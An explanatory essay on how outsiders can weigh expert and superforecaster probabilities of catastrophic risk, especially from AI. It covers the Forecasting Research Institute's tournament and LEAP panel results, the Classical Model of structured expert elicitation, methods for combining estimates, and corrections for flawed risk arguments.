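Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. McCluskey noticed nobody on his teams with substantial expertise in machine learning. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. But selection may also have narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Karger suspects that the most alarmed experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't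 take part because they thought the dangers weren't real, so those who did may have been more worried than most superforecasters. Nobody has measured the net effect of selection on the gap.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved, and the institute could finally score the two groups. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

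Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the typical member of the public would have ranked about 97th among 100 participants. An outsider with no special knowledge would clearly have done better by deferring to either group on questions like these.

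Deferring to a simple rule would have been better still. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

Tetlock's pundits also lost to extrapolation, and the kind of question is part of the reason. Many of the 38 questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change will do very well on such questions until the year a catastrophe occurs.

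The worst misses concerned AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

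Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much this should raise an outsider's trust in the experts on AI progress. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, which is much too high because the outcomes had a common cause. Language models improved faster than people expected, and someone who underestimated that improvement would give all four outcomes too low a probability. A ratio nearer to 4 than to 65 is more defensible.

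On two climate technology questions, however, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

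Across these examples, the experts consistently expected faster technological change than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' where change was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI. Six examples can't settle this, but they are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof that the experts had superior insight.

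### Why accuracy did not favour either side

The most important result for an outsider is that the institute found correlations close to zero between individual participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, for every risk. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. They were on both sides of the dispute over AI, so an outsider could not have settled it by following them.

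The near-zero correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-run questions. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 1%. The best short-run forecasters give estimates between 0.5% and 2%, and the worst give estimates between 0.05% and 20%, with a median of 1% in each group. Skill would have carried over very well, since the best forecasters would all be close to the true risk. The correlation would still be about zero, because their estimates would be no higher or lower on the whole than the others'. Finding out whether skill carries over would require knowing the true risk.

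The result also depends on which questions resolved first. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. If both groups expect the same things by 2024, events up to then can't show which group is right about 2100.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and may show a little more clearly whether superforecasters or experts forecast better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence. Even the stronger result would mainly concern the speed of AI progress, and someone can be right about that and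 wrong about the danger.

### Forecasts of AI since 2022

The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, so its participants might have been unlucky in their timing. Later forecasts provide a check on this, and their record is mixed.

The best results came from a survey that asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to outperform human workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened:

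| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These participants forecast benchmarks well and revenue much worse, even though they were more bullish about AI than almost anyone. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it on the survey's five benchmarks, which is respectable calibration, but only 58% did on revenue. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, so short-run accuracy again didn't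 favour either view.

Some forecasts were also too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had himself expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025. He says he was wrong because the benchmark's difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, and because he had read too much into OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release.

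In 2026 events again moved faster than most forecasts. Late in 2025, the institute's regular panel of AI experts predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed. The test set was small, so a handful of problems made the difference, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

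AI advanced even further in mathematics. In 2022, the typical superforecaster thought it very unlikely that AI would by now be winning gold medals in a mathematics competition for schoolchildren. When Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which had been open since 1859.

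Forecasts about dangerous abilities are closer to catastrophic risk, and specialists have got some of these wrong too. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Their median answer was about 2030, but tests showed that a model released in April 2025 had already done it. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed contained a similar error. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance of happening.

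The biosecurity experts' mistake about the current state of AI also affected their estimate of the danger. They put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached the virologists' level. AI had already reached that level, so by the experts' own reasoning the first figure was five times too low. Outsiders should therefore ask what an expert's estimate assumes about current systems and check whether that is still true, since this is one of the few parts of the estimate they can check.

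### Deferring to superforecasters, or ignoring them

Superforecasters are well calibrated, which is one reason to adopt their figures from the tournament, but they have shown this mostly for probabilities between 10% and 90%. Their estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI is far below that range, and Karger says there is very little research on how accurate anyone is with such low numbers.

It would be feasible to test a forecaster's very low probabilities on ordinary rare events. If she gives each of 100 unrelated events a 0.4% chance and is right, there is about a 67% chance that none of them happens. If the true rate is 3%, that chance is only about 5%. A hundred questions could therefore provide good evidence about whether her 0.4% forecasts are accurate. But the events would have to be things like freak accidents and surprise resignations, and good calibration on those might not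 extend to AI.

Superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk deserve some weight, even though their record lies in geopolitics and they have repeatedly underestimated AI. Ignoring them would be sensible if the question were purely technical, but the risk also depends on whether governments would regulate dangerous systems, whether companies would deploy them anyway and how rival states would behave. The less worried participants in the tournament relied partly on their expectation that regulation or collective action would stop people from using risky systems. Superforecasters, unlike most AI researchers, have a record of predicting how governments behave over months, and this is at least some evidence of how well they can predict that behaviour over decades.

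A forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI will progress and still be right about what would follow. After the tournament, the institute asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, according to Astral Codex Ten. So an outsider who thinks the superforecasters expected AI to progress much too slowly, but trusts their view of how the world would cope, should move to about 1%. Moving to the experts' 3% would also require agreeing with the experts about how dangerous such systems would be, and the benchmark results support that much less.

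The 1% figure may be too low. The question covered both AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2069, and the earlier date would leave much less time to prepare. People who underestimated what AI would be able to do in 2025 may also underestimate what AGI could do. But when the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, most did not want to change their answers, so faster progress alone evidently did not explain their disagreement with the experts.

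Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 33%. He felt some obligation to move towards a large group of experts and proven forecasters who thought it far lower. He lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%, because McCluskey's account had persuaded him that many participants were relying on objections that Alexander had already considered and rejected. Judging the arguments as well as the scores is reasonable, but McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, and his account is weak grounds for setting aside most of what 169 people thought.

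In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy asked whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He used the tournament's forecasts as the best available, but his results depended heavily on which group's figures he chose. Karger advises trying both. If a safeguard is worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.1%, then 0.38% and 3% both justify it, and an outsider doesn't need to choose between them. If it is worth buying only above 1%, the decision depends on a disagreement that no track record can yet resolve, and nobody should present it as a settled calculation.

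### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems can now make forecasts too. The institute runs ForecastBench, which scores them on questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and on questions taken from prediction markets. In mid-2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

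AI systems make skilled forecasting much cheaper for an outsider. An AI system can answer thousands of questions, including hundreds about rare events, so researchers could measure its calibration at low probabilities far more precisely than they can measure a person's. But its record, like a superforecaster's, consists of questions that resolve soon. If it put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, its score on questions about next month's share prices would be no better a reason to believe that estimate than a superforecaster's record would be.

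## How experts' probabilities are elicited and combined

A regulator deciding how strong a reactor must be, or how close to a volcano people may live, can't wait thirty years to learn which experts forecast well, but can test them before using their answers. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. Some versions include seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, to give each expert a small track record in her own field within a day.

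The best-known method that uses seed questions is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. According to *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), it has been used for European and American studies of nuclear safety, forecasts of sea-level rise, and advice during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

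### Testing experts on known answers

Experts in the Classical Model answer with ranges. Suppose a seed question asks how many people in a Dutch province caught salmonella last year, and the answer is in a report that nobody on the panel has seen. An expert gives three numbers:

- her 5% quantile, which she thinks the true number has only a 5% chance of falling below
- her median, which she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low
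- her 95% quantile, which she thinks the true number has only a 5% chance of exceeding

If an expert gives 200, 500 and 1,500 as her three quantiles, she is 90% sure that the true number lies between 200 and 1,500. She estimates the same three quantiles for every seed question and for the questions the regulator needs answered.

The middle column below shows roughly what results to expect from a well-calibrated expert on 20 seed questions. The last column shows an overconfident expert's results.

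| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 9 | 6 |
| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 9 | 6 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 4 |

Eight answers fell outside her 90% intervals, when she should have expected two. To measure the mismatch, the analyst uses a formula that Hanea and Nane (2021) set out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*:

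mismatch = 2M × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four rows

M is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share of answers in a row, s is the actual share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The mismatch is 0 when the actual and expected shares are equal in every row. For the overconfident expert, it is 40 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)], or about 12.45.

Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.006, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Higher scores are better, unlike with the Brier score.

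Most experts do badly on this test. Of 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Cooke and colleagues found almost the same share among 516 experts in later studies. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the right answer half the time or less. The overconfident expert did better than that, since her intervals contained it 12 times out of 20.

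The calibration score is too coarse to rank good experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one expert's median was exactly right on four of them. The expert with the exact medians scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

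### From scores to weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It compares the expert's probabilities for the four regions (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) with the share of the scale that each region covers, using the same kind of sum as the calibration score. On a question about a percentage, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 create regions that cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the scale, which gives an information score of about 1.15. Wider quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give a score of about 0.55.

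An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score. Suppose the overconfident expert has an information score of 2, and a colleague with perfect calibration has an information score of 1. Their products are 0.012 and 1, so the colleague gets about 98.8% of the weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because information scores in the older studies varied only from 0.25 to 3.81, while the best and worst calibration scores on a panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

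Analysts can also give no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff. They usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions, which can leave several distinguished experts with no weight.

The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. Averaging their quantiles is easier but can produce nonsense. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer, whereas averaging the probabilities still allows for the answer to be in either expert's interval.

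### Letting the experts talk

Experts in the Classical Model don't revise their answers after hearing from each other. Three other common methods let them do so:

| Method | How experts interact | Where the final figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They see each other's anonymous estimates and comments, usually over two or three rounds | The mean or median of the last round |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | They make private estimates, then discuss them | One distribution that the group agrees on |
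| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | They make private estimates, then discuss them with a facilitator who discourages consensus | An average of revised private estimates, sometimes with the Classical Model's weights |

Discussion can expose misunderstandings and bring out evidence that only one person has. It can also let a senior or charismatic member dominate, and Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that junior members are often more accurate. They also describe an experiment in which groups had to pick the best job candidate by sharing what each member knew. Before discussion, 11% of members favoured the right candidate. Afterwards, 67% did in groups that had practised disagreeing and 22% did in groups that had practised reaching consensus. This is some reason to prefer IDEA to SHELF, although SHELF's trained facilitators may prevent much of the problem.

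The evidence for using some structured method is better than the evidence for any particular one. In an experiment with 227 people, Delphi groups gave more accurate estimates than groups that simply met and talked. But in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) said they knew of no experiment large enough to compare the Classical Model, SHELF and IDEA properly. The first study to check the accuracy of SHELF's agreed distributions had only three experts.

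Hanea and colleagues also report that credentials and peer recommendations don't predict how well someone judges uncertain facts. An outsider can still use credentials to find people who know the subject, but they are a poor basis for giving one professor's probability more weight than another's.

### Whether the weights help

Cooke and colleagues compared the Classical Model's weights with equal weights for every expert in 49 studies completed between 2006 and 2019, on subjects from airport safety to bioterrorism. They could rarely check the panels' answers to the main questions, so they held back some of the seed questions to test the combined forecasts. In a study with ten seed questions, they calculated weights from eight, tested the combined forecast on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 pairs.

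Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If there were no difference between the two methods, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about 2 in 10 million. On average, the combined forecast's score (calibration multiplied by information) was 63% higher with performance weights.

All of this gain came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was slightly worse with performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. That may be a good trade-off for someone estimating hospital costs, but a range that is too narrow is more dangerous for someone guarding against a catastrophe, because the worst outcomes lie at its edge.

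Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts' scores reflected skill or luck. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on the kinds of questions in these studies.

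Performance weights also improved single best guesses. A plain average of the experts' medians had errors about 58% larger than the median of the best performance-weighted combination.

Cooke has an interest in the success of his own method. Hanea and Nane, who also work with it, reran 74 older studies and reproduced the published scores. Of the 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, performance weights gave clearly better calibration in 51% and equal weights in 8%, with little difference in the rest. This comparison is biased towards performance weights because it tests them on the same questions that analysts used to calculate them.

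Even if weighting helps on average, the weights in a particular study can be unstable. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights 560 times, leaving out a different set of three questions each time. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those had all the weight in some recalculations and none in others. One expert's dominance in such a panel is therefore not enough to show that she is the person to trust.

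### Seed questions for a catastrophe

The Classical Model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. The best seed questions are therefore predictions from the same field that resolve soon after the elicitation, but these are often unavailable. Researchers studying how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently infected had no data on that combination, so they used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

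Comparably close test questions are much harder to find for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Organisers could ask virologists about infection rates in laboratories, or AI researchers about next year's benchmark scores. An expert who gives good ranges for these has shown that she knows the field and is honest about her uncertainty, but this does not show that she can judge an event with no precedent. Hanea and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill carries over even to neighbouring subjects.

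Experts can give a range for a quantity that someone could count, such as salmonella cases, but whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a yes-or-no question, so they give a probability instead. An expert can add that her 5% might be anything from 1% to 20%, but no later observation could show whether the true probability was in that range. Hanea and colleagues suggest asking for such bounds anyway, because doing so may make experts think harder, but using only the best estimate in calculations.

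Organisers could use events as seed questions, but they would need a huge number. *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) gives the rule of thumb that, for reliable calibration scores, the number of questions multiplied by the stated probability should be at least 4. That means 40 questions for events an expert considers 10% likely and 4,000 for events she considers 0.1% likely. Answering 4,000 questions would take her 200 days at 20 a day, which some practitioners consider a reasonable load. Fewer questions could expose a gross error but could not show that 0.1% is about right.

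The Classical Model is more useful for the inputs to a risk estimate than for the final figure. A panel can give tested ranges for how often a type of valve sticks or how many people an infected traveller meets, and analysts can use those ranges to estimate the risk.

### Trouble with very small numbers

People find it hard to put very small probabilities into numbers. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. When they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

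Neither answer looks like a settled belief. Many people who answer in percentages use only whole numbers, which leaves them nothing between 0% and 1%, and 5% may just be a way of saying "unlikely". The examples probably pulled answers down through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. An estimate of 1 in 15 million is about 600 times lower than the 0.004% that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave to extinction from natural causes alone.

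Specialists make related mistakes when they estimate very small percentages. Hanea and Nane report that experts may give 0% as their 5% quantile, which would mean a 5% chance that the true figure is zero or less. If an expert still gives 0% after the analyst explains the problem, the analyst adds a tiny amount, such as 0.00000001, so that the calculation can be done. The calculation then leaves out the expert's real view of the lowest plausible value.

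A few careless answers can also dominate the mean. Suppose 95 people in a survey think an event has a one-in-a-million chance, and five misread the question and answer 10%. The mean is about 0.5%, roughly 5,000 times what the 95 believe. If the 95 had said 8% instead, the same five mistakes would have raised the mean only to 8.1%.

An outsider who sees a small probability from a survey should find out how respondents gave their answers and whether they saw examples first. Similar results from two question formats are a good sign. Wintle and colleagues recommend frequencies such as "3 in 100" because most people reason about them more accurately than about decimals, but the extinction survey suggests that a frequency format with examples can itself create a large bias.

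### What exactly the question asks

The wording of a question can affect experts' forecasts even when the probabilities aren't tiny. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked some of them when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and didn't reach 50% for the automation of every occupation until 2116, 69 years later.

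Respondents may have pictured different things when they read "every task" and "every occupation". The first might suggest a list of tests, and the second might bring to mind judges, priests and nursery teachers. This would explain the gap between the forecasts, but it would also mean that a newspaper could cite the same survey to report that experts expect human-level AI in 2047 or in 2116. The survey also produced a higher estimate for the narrower kind of extinction than for the broader one, which is a similar reason for caution.

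The 2023 survey is too old to show what AI researchers believe now, but it still shows how question wording affects their answers. In a more recent survey, which Sandle (2026) covers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy that depends on how people weigh benefits against dangers, so we cannot convert it into a probability of catastrophe.

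### Combining answers is a judgement too

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The mean of their estimates is 5.05%. Another common way to combine them is the geometric mean of odds, which converts the probabilities to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, multiplies these, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives about 1.0%. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk is above 3%, someone who uses the mean will buy it and someone who uses the geometric mean of odds won't.

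The sensible way to combine experts' probabilities depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose they hold rival theories, one implying a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other 10%, and an outsider has no idea which is right. Imagine 2,000 technologies, half of which behave as the first theory predicts and half as the second does. About 1 technology in the first half and 100 in the second would cause a catastrophe. That is 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%, which is the mean of the two probabilities, so the mean is correct in this case.

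If the experts instead share a theory and are making rough estimates from the same evidence, each estimate may be as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The geometric mean of odds is then more sensible, because it gives a figure about ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one. Experts on catastrophic risk disagree about both theory and details, so there is a case for both methods.

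Adding a third expert shows how the median behaves:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 2.3% |

When the middle expert changes sides, the median rises a hundredfold, while the mean only doubles. With hundreds of respondents, the median is usually much steadier. It has the advantage of being insensitive to wild answers, but this also makes it insensitive to justified alarm. If 49 of 100 experts had good reason to be certain of a disaster, the median would be the same as if those 49 were only a little more worried than the rest.

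When experts' probabilities are combined using the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% makes the combined probability zero, whatever the other experts say. Someone who believes 0.3% and rounds it down to 0% would unintentionally overrule the rest of the panel.

Wintle and colleagues suggest using the median when outliers are probably mistakes and the mean when they may contain important information. They add that the geometric mean of odds has done well in tests, as has "extremising", which moves a combined probability further from 50% on the grounds that each forecaster knows something the others don't. Extremising would lower an estimate of 1%. Forecasters have tested these methods on questions with known answers, but no such test exists for unprecedented catastrophes. Whoever combines the estimates is therefore making a judgement about the risk, and should report the individual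 estimates as well as the combined one.

### A standing panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that began in 2025. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports an early survey answered by 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists, 97 think-tank researchers, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly should make changes of opinion easier to detect than comparing separate surveys would. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, the first to repeat a question from wave one.

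Unlike the Classical Model, LEAP uses medians for its headline figures, so every expert counts equally. But most of its questions will have checkable answers, so researchers could eventually use them as seed questions to see whether the better forecasters are more or less worried than the rest.

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, again with a threshold of 10% of humanity. They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table includes the medians for both scenarios, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the estimates that assumed no scenario, from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*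 (2026).

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

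The 5% estimate for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament. LEAP recruits a much broader group, including many economists, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The median also doesn't show how uncertain the panel is. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

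The institute also asks four leading AI models similar questions and takes the median of their answers. In September 2026 the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, more than twice the experts' figure. For 2050 the models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so a different choice of models could have changed the result considerably.

*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the tenth wave, which asked about benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress was rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it was slow. Anyone using the ninth wave's figures to argue for slowing AI down should weigh them against estimates like these, which come from the same panel and are just as hard to check.

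### The trouble with the scenarios

Critics found a serious mistake in how the institute reported an earlier question about the scenarios. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow. The institute reported these expected shares of the panel as the probabilities of the scenarios.

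A share of votes differs from a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose every panellist is certain both that AI in 2030 will be exactly halfway between the moderate and rapid descriptions and that the panel will split evenly. They will all answer 50% for rapid progress, even though none of them is uncertain about what AI will be like.

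The blogger titotal published a full analysis of the error. The institute corrected its report and its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that these were predictions of how the panel would vote. Combining the ninth wave's risk estimates into one figure requires the probability of each scenario, which the vote shares don't provide, so the 5% that experts gave directly is a better guide to their overall view.

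Critics also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In its original description, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some modern homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have led them to see this scenario as the least that could happen. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and added that some people thought the scenario had already come true.

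Recent progress suggests the opposite problem. In the slow scenario, AI also rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and humans still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath suggests that AI may soon exceed this description, at least in mathematics, if it hasn't already. Robots may still fall well short of the rapid scenario, but the experts' 2% estimate depends on AI staying within the slow one until the end of 2030. An outsider should give that estimate less weight than the panel's other two for 2100.

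## Calculated risks and the chance that the calculation is wrong

Some experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe instead of relying on judgement, as physicists have done for particle colliders and engineers for nuclear reactors. A calculated figure is only right if the argument behind it is sound. Other specialists can check each step, which can make the figure seem more trustworthy than the median of a survey, but experts have made mistakes that neither they nor their reviewers noticed for years.

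Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes such mistakes into account. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument is sound (A). To get P(X), the overall probability of a catastrophe, a reader also has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely a catastrophe would be if it is flawed.

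Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The formula then gives just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. In a million experiments with reports like this one, about 1,000 reports would be flawed, and about one of those 1,000 experiments would end in catastrophe. The other 999,000 experiments together would carry only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe.

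The same reasoning applies when experts call a catastrophe impossible. They have shown that P(X | A) is zero, but the second half of the formula remains. The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. A reader with the same doubts about a report that said 10% would still estimate the risk at about 10%.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A). A worthless argument gives readers no reason to change their minds, so this number is roughly what they would have believed without the report. Someone who would have said one in a thousand ends up at one in a million. Someone who already thought the danger was one in a billion stays there, however many mistakes the report contains. For the same reason, the formula doesn't imply that people should avoid dropping pencils. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping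 it seems just as likely to be disastrous.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: its theory may be inadequate for the purpose, its model may be inadequate, or its calculation may be incorrect. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that specifies where the asteroid is and which planets affect its path, and a calculation based on the model. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model has a 95% chance of being adequate, and the calculation has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all three hold is about 92%.

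Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool and got 20 to 40 million years, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. The true age is about 4.5 billion years.

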